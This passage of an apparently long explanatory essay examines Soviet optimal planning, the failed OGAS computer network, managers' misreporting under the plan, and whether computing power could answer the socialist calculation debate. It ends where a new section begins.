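Kantorovich and his colleagues also used their methods in factories. The best-known case is the Egorov railcar plant in Leningrad, which produced huge amounts of scrap when it cut sheet metal for railway cars. In Gardner's telling, officials used Kantorovich's technique to plan the cuts and reduced the scrap by half. Steel plants in the region relied on that scrap and ran short. The Leningrad party headquarters summoned Kantorovich to answer for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and the military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme.

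Gardner takes this story from a 1978–79 article by Aron Katsenelinboigen, an economist who had helped develop optimal planning before he emigrated. The details of the halved scrap and the summons depend on Katsenelinboigen's account. Vershik partly supports it, recalling that Kantorovich's collaborator Viktor Zalgaller tried to introduce optimal cutting at the Egorov plant. He also recalls that proposals for optimal cutting clashed with bonuses for collecting more waste for recycling, though he doesn't name the factory. The conflict was therefore probably real, even if the ending was exaggerated.

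Supporters of optimal planning could fairly cite the story as a reason to extend the method. Each tonne of sheet the railcar plant saved was one less for the steelworks to make, so a plan covering both would have lowered the steelworks' targets along with their supply of scrap. Because the targets were set separately, the railcar plant's improvement looked like sabotage elsewhere. But even under a joint plan, someone would have had to change the scrap collectors' bonus, and the collectors had good reason to object.

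Kantorovich had more success in about 1959, when the authorities asked him to advise on taxi fares. He gathered 15 to 20 mathematicians, gave each a separate problem, and within a week produced recommendations from a large amount of data. The authorities adopted some of them in 1961, including an initial charge for every ride, and Vershik says that Kantorovich's forecasts of how passengers would respond proved accurate. The centre could carry out this reform by changing a tariff, without needing anyone to report their own capacity to a ministry or a factory to give up its reserves.

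### From one plant to the whole economy

Kantorovich saw early on that his method for planning one plywood plant might also work for the whole economy. He proposed a reform of the prices used in planning to Gosplan, which replied that none was necessary. Orthodox Marxists held that labour was the source of value, but Kantorovich's equations treated labour as one scarce resource among many. In 1943 he gave up economics because continuing had become dangerous. His main book on the subject, largely written during the war, appeared only in 1959. By then he had renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations" because, as Vershik explains with some amusement, Marxists could not argue against the word "objectively".

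Extending the method to a whole economy requires two things that the plywood engineers could take for granted. One is convexity, which means that any blend of two possible plans is also possible. The plywood plant satisfies this because machine time is divisible. It can make 10 and 40 units, or 30 and none, so by spending half the shift on each plan it can make 20 and 20. Gardner shows that if every plant in the country has this property, and national output is the sum of what the plants can make, then an optimal national plan and its prices exist. He adds that he has not found this theorem stated and proved in Kantorovich's work.

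Large projects often break the condition. Halfway between building a railway and not building one is half a railway, which can't take passengers to their destination at the other end. Such an economy may still have a best plan, but there may be no prices at which every manager would choose the right part of it. The socialist calculation debate covers the separate dispute over whether anyone could have computed a national plan at all.

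The other requirement is an objective. The plywood engineers worked from a list of proportions and did not have to ask where it came from. For a whole economy, someone must decide the right mix of tanks, flats and overcoats. The Leningrad economist Viktor Novozhilov took the list of final goods as given and looked for the plan that used the least labour. Other optimal planners proposed to maximise people's satisfaction, which they would first have had to measure. In practice, the leadership set the objective. Katsenelinboigen (1986), in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, argues that economic success depends partly on being able to limit leaders' intentions, "which may not always be good". Honestly reported data and a linear programme might have shown Khrushchev that his meat target was impossible, but if he had asked for a feasible quantity of something useless, the same programme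 would have found the most efficient way to supply it.

Institutions devoted to the idea appeared only after Stalin's death. Kantorovich moved to Novosibirsk in Siberia, where he became deputy director of a laboratory for mathematical economics that opened in 1960. He could not head it because he was not a party member. In 1963 the Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute (TsEMI, from its Russian initials) in Moscow. Its director Nikolai Fedorenko, the critic of the 1965 bonus rules, promoted a programme called the system of optimal functioning of the economy, or SOFE (Boldyrev 2024, *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century*). Ericson (2019), in *The Growth and Marcescence of the "System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy"*, calls it perhaps the most systematic attempt to develop mathematical methods for Soviet planning.

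SOFE was a set of models arranged in levels, like the Soviet administration, so no office had to solve the whole problem at once. In outline, the top level announces prices for widely needed goods such as steel and electricity. Each unit below works out which plan would earn it the most profit at those prices and reports how much steel, for example, it would use. If requests exceed supply, the top level raises the price and asks again. Katsenelinboigen regards this link between levels as the school's main theoretical contribution because it showed how a single enterprise's profit could serve the goal of the whole system.

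It also gave the school a sharp criticism of the profit targets in the 1965 reform. At the wrong prices, the harder a manager works for profit, the further the economy may move from the best plan. Katsenelinboigen thought the reform's supporters had not understood this danger.

The school's practical influence was small. Gosplan opened a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, but demoted it to a subdepartment about ten years later. Gosplan's journal printed ten articles on the subject in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979, then dropped the heading. Just before Kantorovich's book appeared, he told Katsenelinboigen that the new ideas would win over most economists and planners within five to seven years. Katsenelinboigen guessed two generations, and wrote in 1986 that his own guess had been too optimistic.

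### Why would an enterprise tell the truth?

Kantorovich considered incentives in that he expected managers to respond to prices. In his 1975 Nobel lecture he said that planners needed a system of information, accounts, indices and "stimuli" that would let local managers judge their decisions from the standpoint of the whole economy. He had some successes with prices. For instance, planners began to charge for land, water and forests, which they had treated as free, and he counted this among his greatest achievements.

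In this view, factories behave badly because prices are wrong. If a factory makes sofas too large because large sofas earn more roubles, the planner should correct the price, and the director will then choose a better size out of self-interest. Correcting prices works well against one kind of gaming, the neglect of whatever the indicator leaves out, as long as the planner knows what customers want and can describe it in enough detail. But the planner computes the prices from the capacities that directors report, and directors have the same reason as before to understate those capacities.

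A comparison Kantorovich made in 1960, quoted by Boldyrev, suggests why he passed over this. A hanging chain takes the right curve even if the person holding it knows no mathematics, but a slide built for the fastest descent has the right curve only if its designer knows the calculus of variations. Kantorovich likened the socialist economy to the slide because its quality depends on the planner's skill. The comparison assumes that the designer's measurements are correct and leaves out people who might have an interest in falsifying them.

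Gardner judges that Kantorovich showed very little interest in the institutions needed to carry out an optimal plan. He adds that the optimal planning school could never account for the many information problems of Soviet planning, which called for a far more radical reform than any the school proposed.

Members of the school have answered in different ways. Katsenelinboigen largely concedes the point. He writes that supporters of optimal planning had implicitly assumed that enterprises wanted to give their superiors complete and accurate information about capacity, and would try to exceed their plans. He says the theory had to derive this behavior from what the people in the enterprise stood to gain, rather than assume it.

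He still defends the mathematics, arguing that a planner who understood shadow prices could make rough decisions in the right direction even if no computer ever solved the national plan. He also expected any reformed economy, including one with markets, to need people trained in these methods. He considers the methods necessary for a well-run economy but insufficient without political reform. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but it gives up the hope of a better economy without any loss of official power, which he says attracted the leadership to mathematical planning.

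Vershik instead blames the command system. He recalls that in the early years one could explain the resistance in the factories by ignorance and ideological stupidity, but later experience convinced him that the system could not accept any serious innovation. That may well be true, but it supports Gardner's criticism more than it answers it, since the school had designed its plans for that system.

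Politics also limited what the school could write. Boldyrev notes that mathematical economists sometimes used formalism to hide their message that the country should replace overcentralised planning with incentives and something closer to markets. Some Soviet mathematicians could analyse dishonest reports. Yuri Germeyer and his colleagues in Moscow were studying games between a superior and a subordinate who know different things. But official ideology allowed only "optimal planning" and ruled out any endorsement of models of conflict between self-interested people. Economists could therefore publish models of factories with different machines much more easily than models of directors who lied about their machines.

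*Plan, Market, and Measurement* (Katsenelinboigen, Kuboniwa and Iwata, 1984) gives an everyday example of the alternative. Two people want to share a bottle of wine equally, but their glasses have different shapes. A leader could hire a mathematician to measure the volume in each glass, or one person could pour and the other choose. The second method needs no measurement by anyone in authority, because the person pouring loses by pouring unevenly.

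At least one Soviet group looked for a rule of this kind for planning. In 1970 Vladimir Burkov and Alexander Lerner published a scheme meant to give enterprises an incentive to disclose their true capacities. Lerner then said he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and lost his job. According to Katsenelinboigen, no one developed the work significantly further.

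## What would OGAS have measured, and what did the computers that were installed change?

Optimal planning required figures from every enterprise in the country, and around 1960 Soviet clerks were still compiling them with abacuses, adding machines and punched cards. A national computer network was meant to compile them far faster. The Soviet Union never built one, but it installed thousands of separate computer systems, and their record gives some idea of how managers would have treated the network.

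### Kitov asks the army to share

Anatoly Kitov, an engineer colonel at a Defence Ministry computer centre, made the first proposal in 1959. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) describes it as a "unified automated management system" that would link computers at large factories and government agencies. Kitov wanted the armed forces and the planners to use the same machines. The historian Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the computer centres would have been underground and would have processed military information in wartime. In peacetime there would have been much less of it to process, leaving time for economic problems.

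Kitov presented the plan to about two dozen people, most of them generals, and a commission rejected it. In Kitov's account, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the commission thought it wrong to mix military and civilian tasks. He suspected that senior party people were really worried that computers would put many of them out of work. The party expelled him, and he lost his post.

Economists approached the Defence Ministry again in the mid-1960s, when it was building its own network. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that neither would get any if they cooperated.

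### What would have gone into OGAS?

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began work on a civilian network in 1962. His plan grew into OGAS, a nationwide automated system for collecting and processing economic data for planning and management. The design had three levels: one main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres in large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at factories and other important sites. Information would travel up from the terminals, and plans and instructions would travel down.

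Later designs were even larger. *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote for the CIA, describes one with 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres belonging to particular industries and 22,000 others. The contractor sees the idea as a natural outgrowth of a campaign to centralise and mechanise bookkeeping that began in the late 1950s. OGAS would therefore probably have collected much the same data as the existing forms, such as output, deliveries, stocks, wages and plan fulfilment, but sooner and in more detail.

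Most of these figures would have had to come from enterprise staff, since few factories had instruments that recorded production automatically. Terminals could get the figures to planners in Moscow faster, but the clerks reporting them would still work for the factory director.

Glushkov had seen people inflate their claims in his own institute. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in January 1982 shortly before he died, describes a dispute there over office space. His deputies had spent six months on it without allocating anything. They would calculate how many square metres a department needed, and its head would come back with a different number. Departments also counted the same workplaces two or three times, which Glushkov called "the basis for all the frauds".

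He responded with a procedure in which the departments no longer supplied the figures. A technical worker would keep a file on every room and update it from personnel office records of who had joined or left. The chief engineer would set a standard for how much space each piece of equipment needed. This is independent measurement on a small scale. The design is sensible because the personnel office has no particular reason to exaggerate a department's need for rooms. It also had the support of a director who wanted a true answer.

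A national network would have lacked both advantages. There was no neutral equivalent of the personnel office for a steelworks' output, and the ministry above the steelworks had its own plan to fulfil. There were also many more than two levels between the Politburo and a workshop foreman. Glushkov found that his way of delegating worked with two levels of subordinates below him but much less well with more, because his deputies would not give up decisions that carried real power, such as who got housing.

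### The refusal of 1970

The party and government took a first step in 1963 by ordering experiments with computers in factories and plans for a state network of computer centres. Design work ran from 1964 to 1966, but the necessary hardware did not exist. According to the CIA study, the statistical office and Gosplan both wanted to lead the project, while others thought both agencies' interests were too narrow to serve factories and ministries as well.

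By 1970 Glushkov's full plan was ready for the Politburo. New East Digital Archive reports that the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised to back it. Glushkov expected the network to save five times its cost over the first 15 years. On 1 October the leadership refused to fund it. The 1971 party congress endorsed OGAS as a goal, but in practice it supported only the expansion of local computer systems.

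P2P Foundation's *OGAS* blames bureaucratic infighting. In its account, the project came under the statistical office, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw this as a threat to his own ministry. But TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* lists the statistical office among the main opponents, along with Gosplan and the ministries, because the office feared losing influence. Both accounts may be right, since the statistical office had good reason to want a national network it controlled and to oppose one run by somebody else.

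Some economists objected on other grounds, fearing that the network would use up money needed for economic reform. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) quotes one who compared the computer centres to the pyramids, a pointless project that had helped turn a fertile country into a desert. Their fear had some basis, since OGAS was an alternative to reform as well as a competitor for funds. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) describes OGAS as the technological version of reform and the successor to the failed changes of 1965.

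According to Amusing Planet, the plan's biggest problem was that it would work only if the government introduced all of it. A computer can match steel production to steel use only if both the steelworks and their customers are connected, so the first thousand terminals might cost a great deal and change very little. Each year of delay would then have been another reason to stop the project.

### Who stopped the network?

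The two historians who have written most about the failure both attribute it more to politics than to technology, but they blame different things. Gerovitch argues in Baltic Worlds that computerised decisions threatened the established hierarchy, and that officials at every level resisted them. Few refused outright, but they reviewed, revised and reorganised the proposals until the reform came to a halt. The network had been designed to serve that reform, so it was left without a clear purpose.

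In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) puts more weight on rivalry between institutions. He argues that the Soviet projects failed because of unregulated competition between self-interested ministries and agencies, which meant the planned economy was not centralised enough to build a network for central planning. The Americans, by contrast, he says, built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation between researchers.

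These explanations overlap and are not entirely independent. Peters recalls that Gerovitch sent him a draft of his main article on the subject in 2008, and Gerovitch thanks Peters in Baltic Worlds for sharing archival findings. But their explanations lead to different conclusions about OGAS. If Peters is right, a leader strong enough to make the ministries cooperate could have had a working network. Gerovitch thinks the network would have disappointed its designers even if it had been built. *A lost cyber utopia* quotes his remark that the designers hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

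The Defence Ministry's refusal to share its network fits Peters's account well, since it was about money rather than economic reform. The ministries' use of computers in the 1970s fits Gerovitch's account better. In Nautilus, he describes how each ministry created its own system, incompatible with the others, and used it to protect its position.

The Soviet Union was also short of computers. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a count from January 1970 of 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, against 62,500 in the United States. Fedorenko's institute in Moscow, the centre of the optimal planning school, got its first computer only in 1967. It was slow and unreliable, and the staff installed it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own. Even with the Politburo's full support, Glushkov would have struggled to find equipment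 for 20,000 terminals in the 1970s.

### What the money bought

The government did spend heavily on computers. The CIA study puts expected spending on computing in the economy from 1966 to 1985 at 24.5 billion roubles. Much of it went on automated management systems, which Soviet officials called ASUs, from the Russian initials. The name covered anything from simple bookkeeping programs to systems for an entire ministry.

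By the end of 1985 industry had 3,672 such systems for managing enterprises, equal to 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees had one. Factories used them mainly for accounting. In the 1970s accounting made up 40 to 50 percent of the calculations, and most of the rest went into drawing up annual plans from targets the ministry had already set. In a 1984 survey in Lithuania, more than 70 percent of the tasks were of a kind that the contractor interprets as accounting.

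The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week, and errors were common because operators still typed much of the data onto punched cards or paper tape. Rules allowed computers to use the ordinary telephone network for only nine minutes in every hour. On switched lines about one character in a thousand could arrive wrong, so a long table of output figures would probably contain several mistakes even if nobody had falsified it.

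Hardly any of the systems were networked. The contractor struggled to find any ministry with true network connections to its enterprises' computers. Most data still travelled on paper, on magnetic tape or by teletype, and ministry staff retyped much of it when it arrived.

Ministries nevertheless kept asking for more data. The Minsk Tractor Plant was supplying five times as much as the statistical office had approved. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that the number of documents circulating in the economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. That 200-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the CIA study, in which the collection of statistics less than tripled, growing by 70 percent in the late 1970s and another 60 percent in the early 1980s. The two figures may measure different things. By either measure the centre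 was getting much more data, and Gerovitch says officials lower down often distorted it to make things look better than they were.

### Why would a director want a good database?

A director had good reason to want a computer, which brought prestige and could replace a roomful of clerks, but less reason to want one that made the enterprise's records easy to check. With paper records, the planning department, the bookkeepers and the warehouse could each keep slightly different figures. Nobody could compare them quickly, and if an inspector found a discrepancy, the director could call it a calculating error. The CIA study lists these as advantages of the old methods, and argues that a system with automatic sensors and good analytical programs would "leave an enterprise director naked before his critics".

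The early systems did not go nearly that far, since each department's program kept its own files. A factory could save on clerks and still conceal idle machines, hoarded materials or wages paid for days without work. Most reports listed the same quantities as the old paper ones. The contractor suspects that managers preferred it this way, and that automatic sensors were scarce because of low demand as well as bad manufacturing. Officials above the factory could also need some creative accounting to show that they had fulfilled the plan.

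Computers did make some cheating more complicated. Suppose a factory plans to make 10,000 radio cabinets using 2 kilograms of steel each, so it needs 20 tonnes, but the director wants 24. The director could enter 2.4 kilograms per cabinet in the database, and the computer would produce an official-looking request for 24 tonnes. But other programs use the same figure, so at the end of the year the database would show no steel left while 4 tonnes lay in the warehouse. The director would have to falsify the stock records too, or hope that nobody checked. Alternatively, the director could leave the database alone and change the total on the printed request, but anyone who multiplied 10,000 by 2 could discover the change.

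The false figure per cabinet is harder to detect, because an outsider would have to know how much steel a cabinet really needs. The contractor also reports that stock databases often differed substantially from what was in the warehouse. Fraud may explain some of these differences, but typing errors and missing paperwork could easily explain much of them.

### Honest figures that nobody used

The Barnaul Radio Factory in Siberia had one of the most publicised computer systems in the country. The system's designers, at the Academy of Sciences' computer centre in Novosibirsk, saw that bad data was partly a problem of incentives, so they gave workers a reason to enter accurate figures. This worked well inside the factory, and reports credited optimal planning there with a 7 percent rise in production. But the ministry kept cutting the factory's requests for materials, even when accurate computer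 reports supported them.

The ministry had a reason to cut every request. It knew that factories padded their requests, and if it started to trust computer printouts, every factory would have a reason to produce padded printouts. If the ministry takes 10 percent off every request, a factory that needs 100 tonnes gets 90 if it asks for 100, and about 100 if it asks for 111. Barnaul's better data could not help much as long as the ministry could not tell it from another factory's padded figures.

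In several cases, ministries insisted on plans that a computer had shown to be impossible. The oil ministry had to divide its own target among its enterprises even though none of them could meet their share. Workers in the industry followed these official plans rather than the optimal ones because the official plans determined their bonuses.

The Lvov television plant, in western Ukraine, installed a system that tracked production and was designed to manage supplies to within minutes, but the supply organisations planned deliveries only to within three or four months. Managers had expected the system to cut lost working time considerably. Lost time barely changed, because knowing exactly when parts ran out did little to get more of them delivered.

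The fishing ministry took a better approach and let trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 percent better than the traditional ones but still 7 to 8 percent worse than the computer's optimum. The captains kept a margin for bad luck. The ministry deliberately gave up part of the hidden capacity but got a real improvement that the captains were willing to accept.

### Gaming the computer centres

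The computer centres had their own success indicator, the number of hours a day their machines ran. The CIA study shows that this was a poor measure of useful work. Centres competed for customers, sometimes for jobs of no value, and had little reason to buy software that would finish the work sooner. In 1986 the head of the new State Committee for Computing said that the standard mainframes ran for 11 hours each working day but spent only 3 or 4 of those hours on useful calculations. At the statistical office's centres, the average jumped from 13.6 hours a day to 20.3 in 1985, possibly because that was the last year of a five-year plan.

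Billing was also by the hour. At a shared centre in Tallinn, customers paid for a full hour even when they were just typing at a terminal and used a few seconds of the computer's time. The centre later divided the charge among everyone using the machine at the same time, but a Soviet article still called the arrangement "eyewash" that let the centre easily exceed its financial plan. Customers complained in the corridors but not officially, partly because they weren't spending their own money.

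Other centres with the same price list had installed programs that recorded how much machine time each customer used, without handwritten entries. According to the article, this made exaggeration impossible. It was a small but clear success for independent measurement, because staff could no longer inflate a bill by falsifying the log. But an accurate log can't show whether a calculation was worth doing, and a centre with a target for running hours could still meet it by running useless calculations overnight.

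### How far to trust the 1987 study

The contractor worked mostly from Soviet journals, newspapers and official statistics. The official number of management systems probably includes some that barely functioned. The reported savings are particularly doubtful because the contractor warns that some of the calculations behind them may have been deliberately distorted. Barnaul and Lvov were showpieces that Soviet authors had chosen to write about, which makes their problems more telling, but we can't tell from them how ordinary factories fared.

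The CIA study cites Soviet publications for the ministry's cuts at Barnaul, the late supplies at Lvov and the computer centres' wasted hours. Its claim that directors kept their computers weak in order to hide things is less well supported, because it rests much more on reasoning about what they stood to gain. The contractor often writes that managers "could" do something, or that a motive "may explain" a dull report, but small disks and bad software could also explain such reports. The contractor thinks few enterprises had direct links to their ministries mainly because equipment and telephone lines were bad, though directors may also have resisted.

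If hardware was the main problem, a richer country might have made OGAS work. But Barnaul already had the accurate data that OGAS was supposed to provide, and the ministry went on as before.

Chile tried a smaller version under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. Project Cybersyn, designed in 1971 by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, used telex machines to send production figures from state-run factories to a computer in Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. Beer wanted factories to have a chance to solve a problem before the system alerted anyone higher up, which would have given managers less reason to hide it. But the factories still supplied the figures, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could see how they would behave under years of pressure to meet targets. Buckermann's *On Socialist Cybernetics* treats Cybersyn and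 OGAS as two attempts to replace part of government by people with an administration based on information, and observes that the socialist states grew stronger instead of withering away.

### What could a finished OGAS have changed?

Nobody built OGAS, so we can only infer the answer from the systems that were installed and from older frauds in paper records. Suppose the Politburo had paid for everything, the telephone lines had worked and every large enterprise had a terminal by about 1980, but bonuses and the shortage of goods had not changed.

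The network would probably have helped most where factories neglected what their targets left out, at least when that was the assortment of goods. OGAS could have collected orders for steel sheet by thickness and worked out a plan to meet them, perhaps with shadow prices that made thin sheet worth rolling. It could also have saved the contract-by-contract delivery rule of the late 1970s, because a central, dated record of every change would have settled many disputes over who had broken a contract.

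Quality would have been much harder to measure. A furniture factory is unlikely to report that its sofas fall apart. Buyers could have reported it through their own terminals, but a buyer with only one supplier would have had the same reason as before to keep quiet. And if ministries could still change a failing factory's plan mid-year, the new record would show a legal change.

How much OGAS helped against pripiski would have depended on who else entered data. The Cheliabinsk tank factory could just as easily have typed its false August report into a terminal. But if the railway had separately recorded when the tanks were loaded, a simple program could have found that many left in mid-September. Borrowing a few days from the next month, which was probably the most common fraud, would have become much riskier.

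Frauds that involved the buyer would have been harder to catch. In the Ovruch potato scheme, the buyer's and sellers' records matched, so OGAS would have exposed it only if somebody had thought to compare them with the farms' bank balances. In Riazan, bankers already knew about the farms' debts. A computer could have listed the debts alongside the deliveries, but an official would still have had to show the list to Khrushchev. The network would have helped leaders who wanted to find fraud, and it would have made it harder for any who didn't to claim they were unaware of it.

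OGAS would have helped least with hidden capacity. The database would have held the capacity each enterprise declared and the output it achieved, and a careful director made sure these agreed. Sensors on the machines could have shown when they stood idle or ran slowly. By 1985 the Soviet Union had more computer systems for controlling industrial processes than for managing enterprises, so linking the process-control systems to OGAS was at least conceivable. Planners could also have compared the same type of lathe in fifty factories and questioned the slowest. This would have caught a director who understated capacity much more than the others did, but not an understatement they all shared.

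Better figures might have made directors more cautious. With OGAS, a ministry would have learned of an extra machine within a day and could have raised the target within a week, so directors who were holding back output might have had even more reason to do so. The reformers around Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, wanted enterprises to report less to the state, and the statistical office announced a cut of 50 percent. The CIA study suggests that directors who expected less interference might be more willing to keep realistic data and use optimisation programs.

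## Does the socialist calculation debate show that enough computing power would have sufficed?

The Soviet Union never had the machines that OGAS needed, so its experience alone can't show what better ones would have done. Economists elsewhere had been arguing since 1920 about whether planners could do without markets, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. Critics of planning made three separate objections: that nobody can compute a good plan, that nobody can collect the knowledge it needs, and that people will not report truthfully or carry out the plan. Writers on both sides often treat these as one objection, which makes it easy to think that a faster computer would overcome all three.

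### What does a railway cost?

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railway. It could list the iron, coal and hours of work the line would use, and the transport costs it would save, but it could not compare the two lists without a common unit. A private company uses money prices as that unit. Under full socialism the state owns every mine and steelworks, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no prices. People could still trade consumer goods, so the government might know what they wanted, but it would not know the cheapest way to make it.

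Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the unit of calculation. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours in total. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, the second needs nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. The two products are equal in labour hours, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

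These arguments do not depend on anyone lying. Mises expected state managers to lack an owner's motives, but he thought planners would not know what to do even if everyone worked zealously.

Kantorovich's mathematics answers much of Mises's argument. Paul Cockshott's *Mises, Kantorovich and Socialist Economic Calculation* illustrates this with an imaginary economy that can get electricity from windmills or dams, although each dam floods a fertile valley. With 104,000 workers, the best plan has 541 windmills and no dams. With 50,000, it has two dams and 23 windmills, because there are too few people to farm all the valleys and also build farm machinery. The program finds these plans from physical quantities alone, without market prices, so Mises was wrong that only a market can guide such a choice. But someone still has to supply those quantities, such as the 10,000 workers and 1,000 machines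 needed to farm a valley.

### Lange's imitation market

In the 1930s the economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that planners might write down the equations for a whole economy but could never solve them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that they didn't need to. In his scheme, which Lange (1967) recalls in *The Computer and the Market*, a planning board starts with arbitrary prices, raises them for goods in shortage, lowers them for goods in surplus, and repeats this until supply and demand match. Managers treat these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until making one more unit costs as much as its price.

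Many economists thought this settled the debate. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, quote the American economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled a general feeling that Lange had won because a board would only have to watch its warehouse stocks. In 1990, with the Soviet economy failing, Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right.

Nearly 30 years after proposing the scheme, Lange thought even its trial and error was out of date. He believed a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was just a pre-electronic computing device. But he accepted that some economic problems would be too large for any computer, and he wanted consumers to keep buying in markets.

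The newer version of Lange's scheme calculates faster but depends more on what managers choose to report. A board that watches its warehouses can see a steel shortage without knowing in advance how much steel each factory would want at each price. A computer that runs the trials internally needs those figures beforehand, and only the factories can supply them.

### How long would a national plan take?

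Nikolai Fedorenko, who ran the optimal planning institute in Moscow, reportedly joked that computers could draw up a complete and consistent plan for the following year, but would need 30,000 years to do it. The economist Yuri Maltsev tells the story in a foreword to Mises's essay.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, make the opposite case. They want planners to count costs in labour time, including the labour that went into materials. If *l* is the direct labour in a product, and each *a* is the amount of another product used to make it, the labour content *v* of product 1 is

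*v*₁ = *l*₁ + *a*₁₁*v*₁ + *a*₁₂*v*₂ + … + *a*₁ₙ*v*ₙ

with one such equation for every product. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 10 hours of direct work and a tonne of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 4 hours and a fifth of a tonne of steel. A computer can start with the direct labour, 10 and 4, and put those figures into the equations to get 14 and 6. The next rounds give 16 and 6.8, then 16.8 and 7.2, and the numbers settle at 17.5 hours for steel and 7.5 for coal. The same method shows how much of everything the economy must make to deliver a given list of final goods.

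For 10 million products, the time needed depends enormously on the method. The last column below updates Cottrell and Cockshott's figures for a machine that carries out a billion billion instructions a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers since 2022.

| Method | Instructions | Supercomputer of the mid-1980s | Fastest machines since 2022, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 10²² | 1.5 million years | 3 hours |
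| Approximate in 20 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 years | 0.02 seconds |
| The same, skipping inputs a product doesn't use | 2 × 10¹¹ | 17 minutes | under a millionth of a second |

The large saving in the bottom row comes from assuming that a typical product has about 100 direct inputs, not 10 million.

But this is not yet planning in Kantorovich's sense. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) objected that an earlier paper by Cockshott only added up the resources a plan would need once somebody had decided what to make and how. The plywood engineers already knew how to add, but they needed to know which machine should peel which wood, and that choice makes the problem hard. Shalizi's objection seems right, and it applies to the table too.

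Shalizi had estimated the harder calculation a few weeks earlier, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The best guaranteed time for solving a linear programme with *n* variables grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, good software on a desktop computer could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. The economist Alec Nove had counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan must also specify where each product is. A thousand places would bring the total to 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

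Accepting a rougher plan would save very little of that time. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to the factories, as some of Kantorovich's followers hoped to do, would not help either, because no known method finds the prices faster than the plan.

The fastest supercomputers now do about ten million times as many operations a second as a good desktop did in 2012. If a planner could use all of that speed, Shalizi's thousand-year computation would take about an hour, or about a week without the generous rounding. But the time depends heavily on how much detail the plan contains. Shalizi also considers a million distinctions for each product instead of a thousand, to allow for dates as well as places. Even with the generous rounding, that plan would take today's fastest machines about three million years.

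These figures are upper limits, and real problems can be much easier. Cockshott reports that in the mid-2000s researchers solved linear programmes with up to a billion variables on machines with more than a thousand processors, and that computers with four processors solved problems with around a million variables in half an hour. If the time had grown as fast as Shalizi's formula allows, the billion-variable problems would have taken about 7,000 years, so they must have had a structure that made them easier to solve.

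Shalizi replies that such results depend on problems that split into nearly separate parts, and on knowing beforehand where to split them. An economy doesn't split so neatly, if only because everything needs labour. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), the economist John Quiggin agreed with Shalizi that finding prices is as hard as finding the plan, but questioned how much such connections between industries matter. Labour may be a poor example, since planners could put a provisional price on it, solve each industry separately and then adjust the price. Steel, power and transport connect industries in more complicated ways. Nobody has had the data to show how hard the calculation would be for a real national economy.

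### Half a railway

Linear programmes also leave out all-or-nothing projects such as Mises's railway. Shalizi gives the example of regular flights from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which need a crew and fuel however few passengers they carry. Fifty such projects can be combined in about a million billion ways, and each further project doubles that number.

It is no longer safe to assume, as Shalizi did, that nobody can do drastically better on problems of this kind than search through the possible answers. A precise version of that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*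 (October 2026). But a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be impractically long for a problem with billions of variables. Whether a genuinely fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Planners wouldn't need to find the perfect answer. Airlines decide whether to open routes without proving that no better network exists. Shalizi also points out that large fixed costs invalidate the standard proofs that markets are efficient, so these costs count against planning only if markets handle them better.

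The claim that a plan can't be computed has therefore become much weaker since Hayek and Robbins made it. A computer that solved a realistic national plan in time for planners to use it would refute the claim, and faster machines bring that closer. But they would have come too late for the Soviet Union. Its first national table of inputs and outputs, in 1960, covered 157 products, and Cottrell and Cockshott themselves date the necessary technology to the mid-1980s at the earliest.

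### Knowledge that nobody has written down

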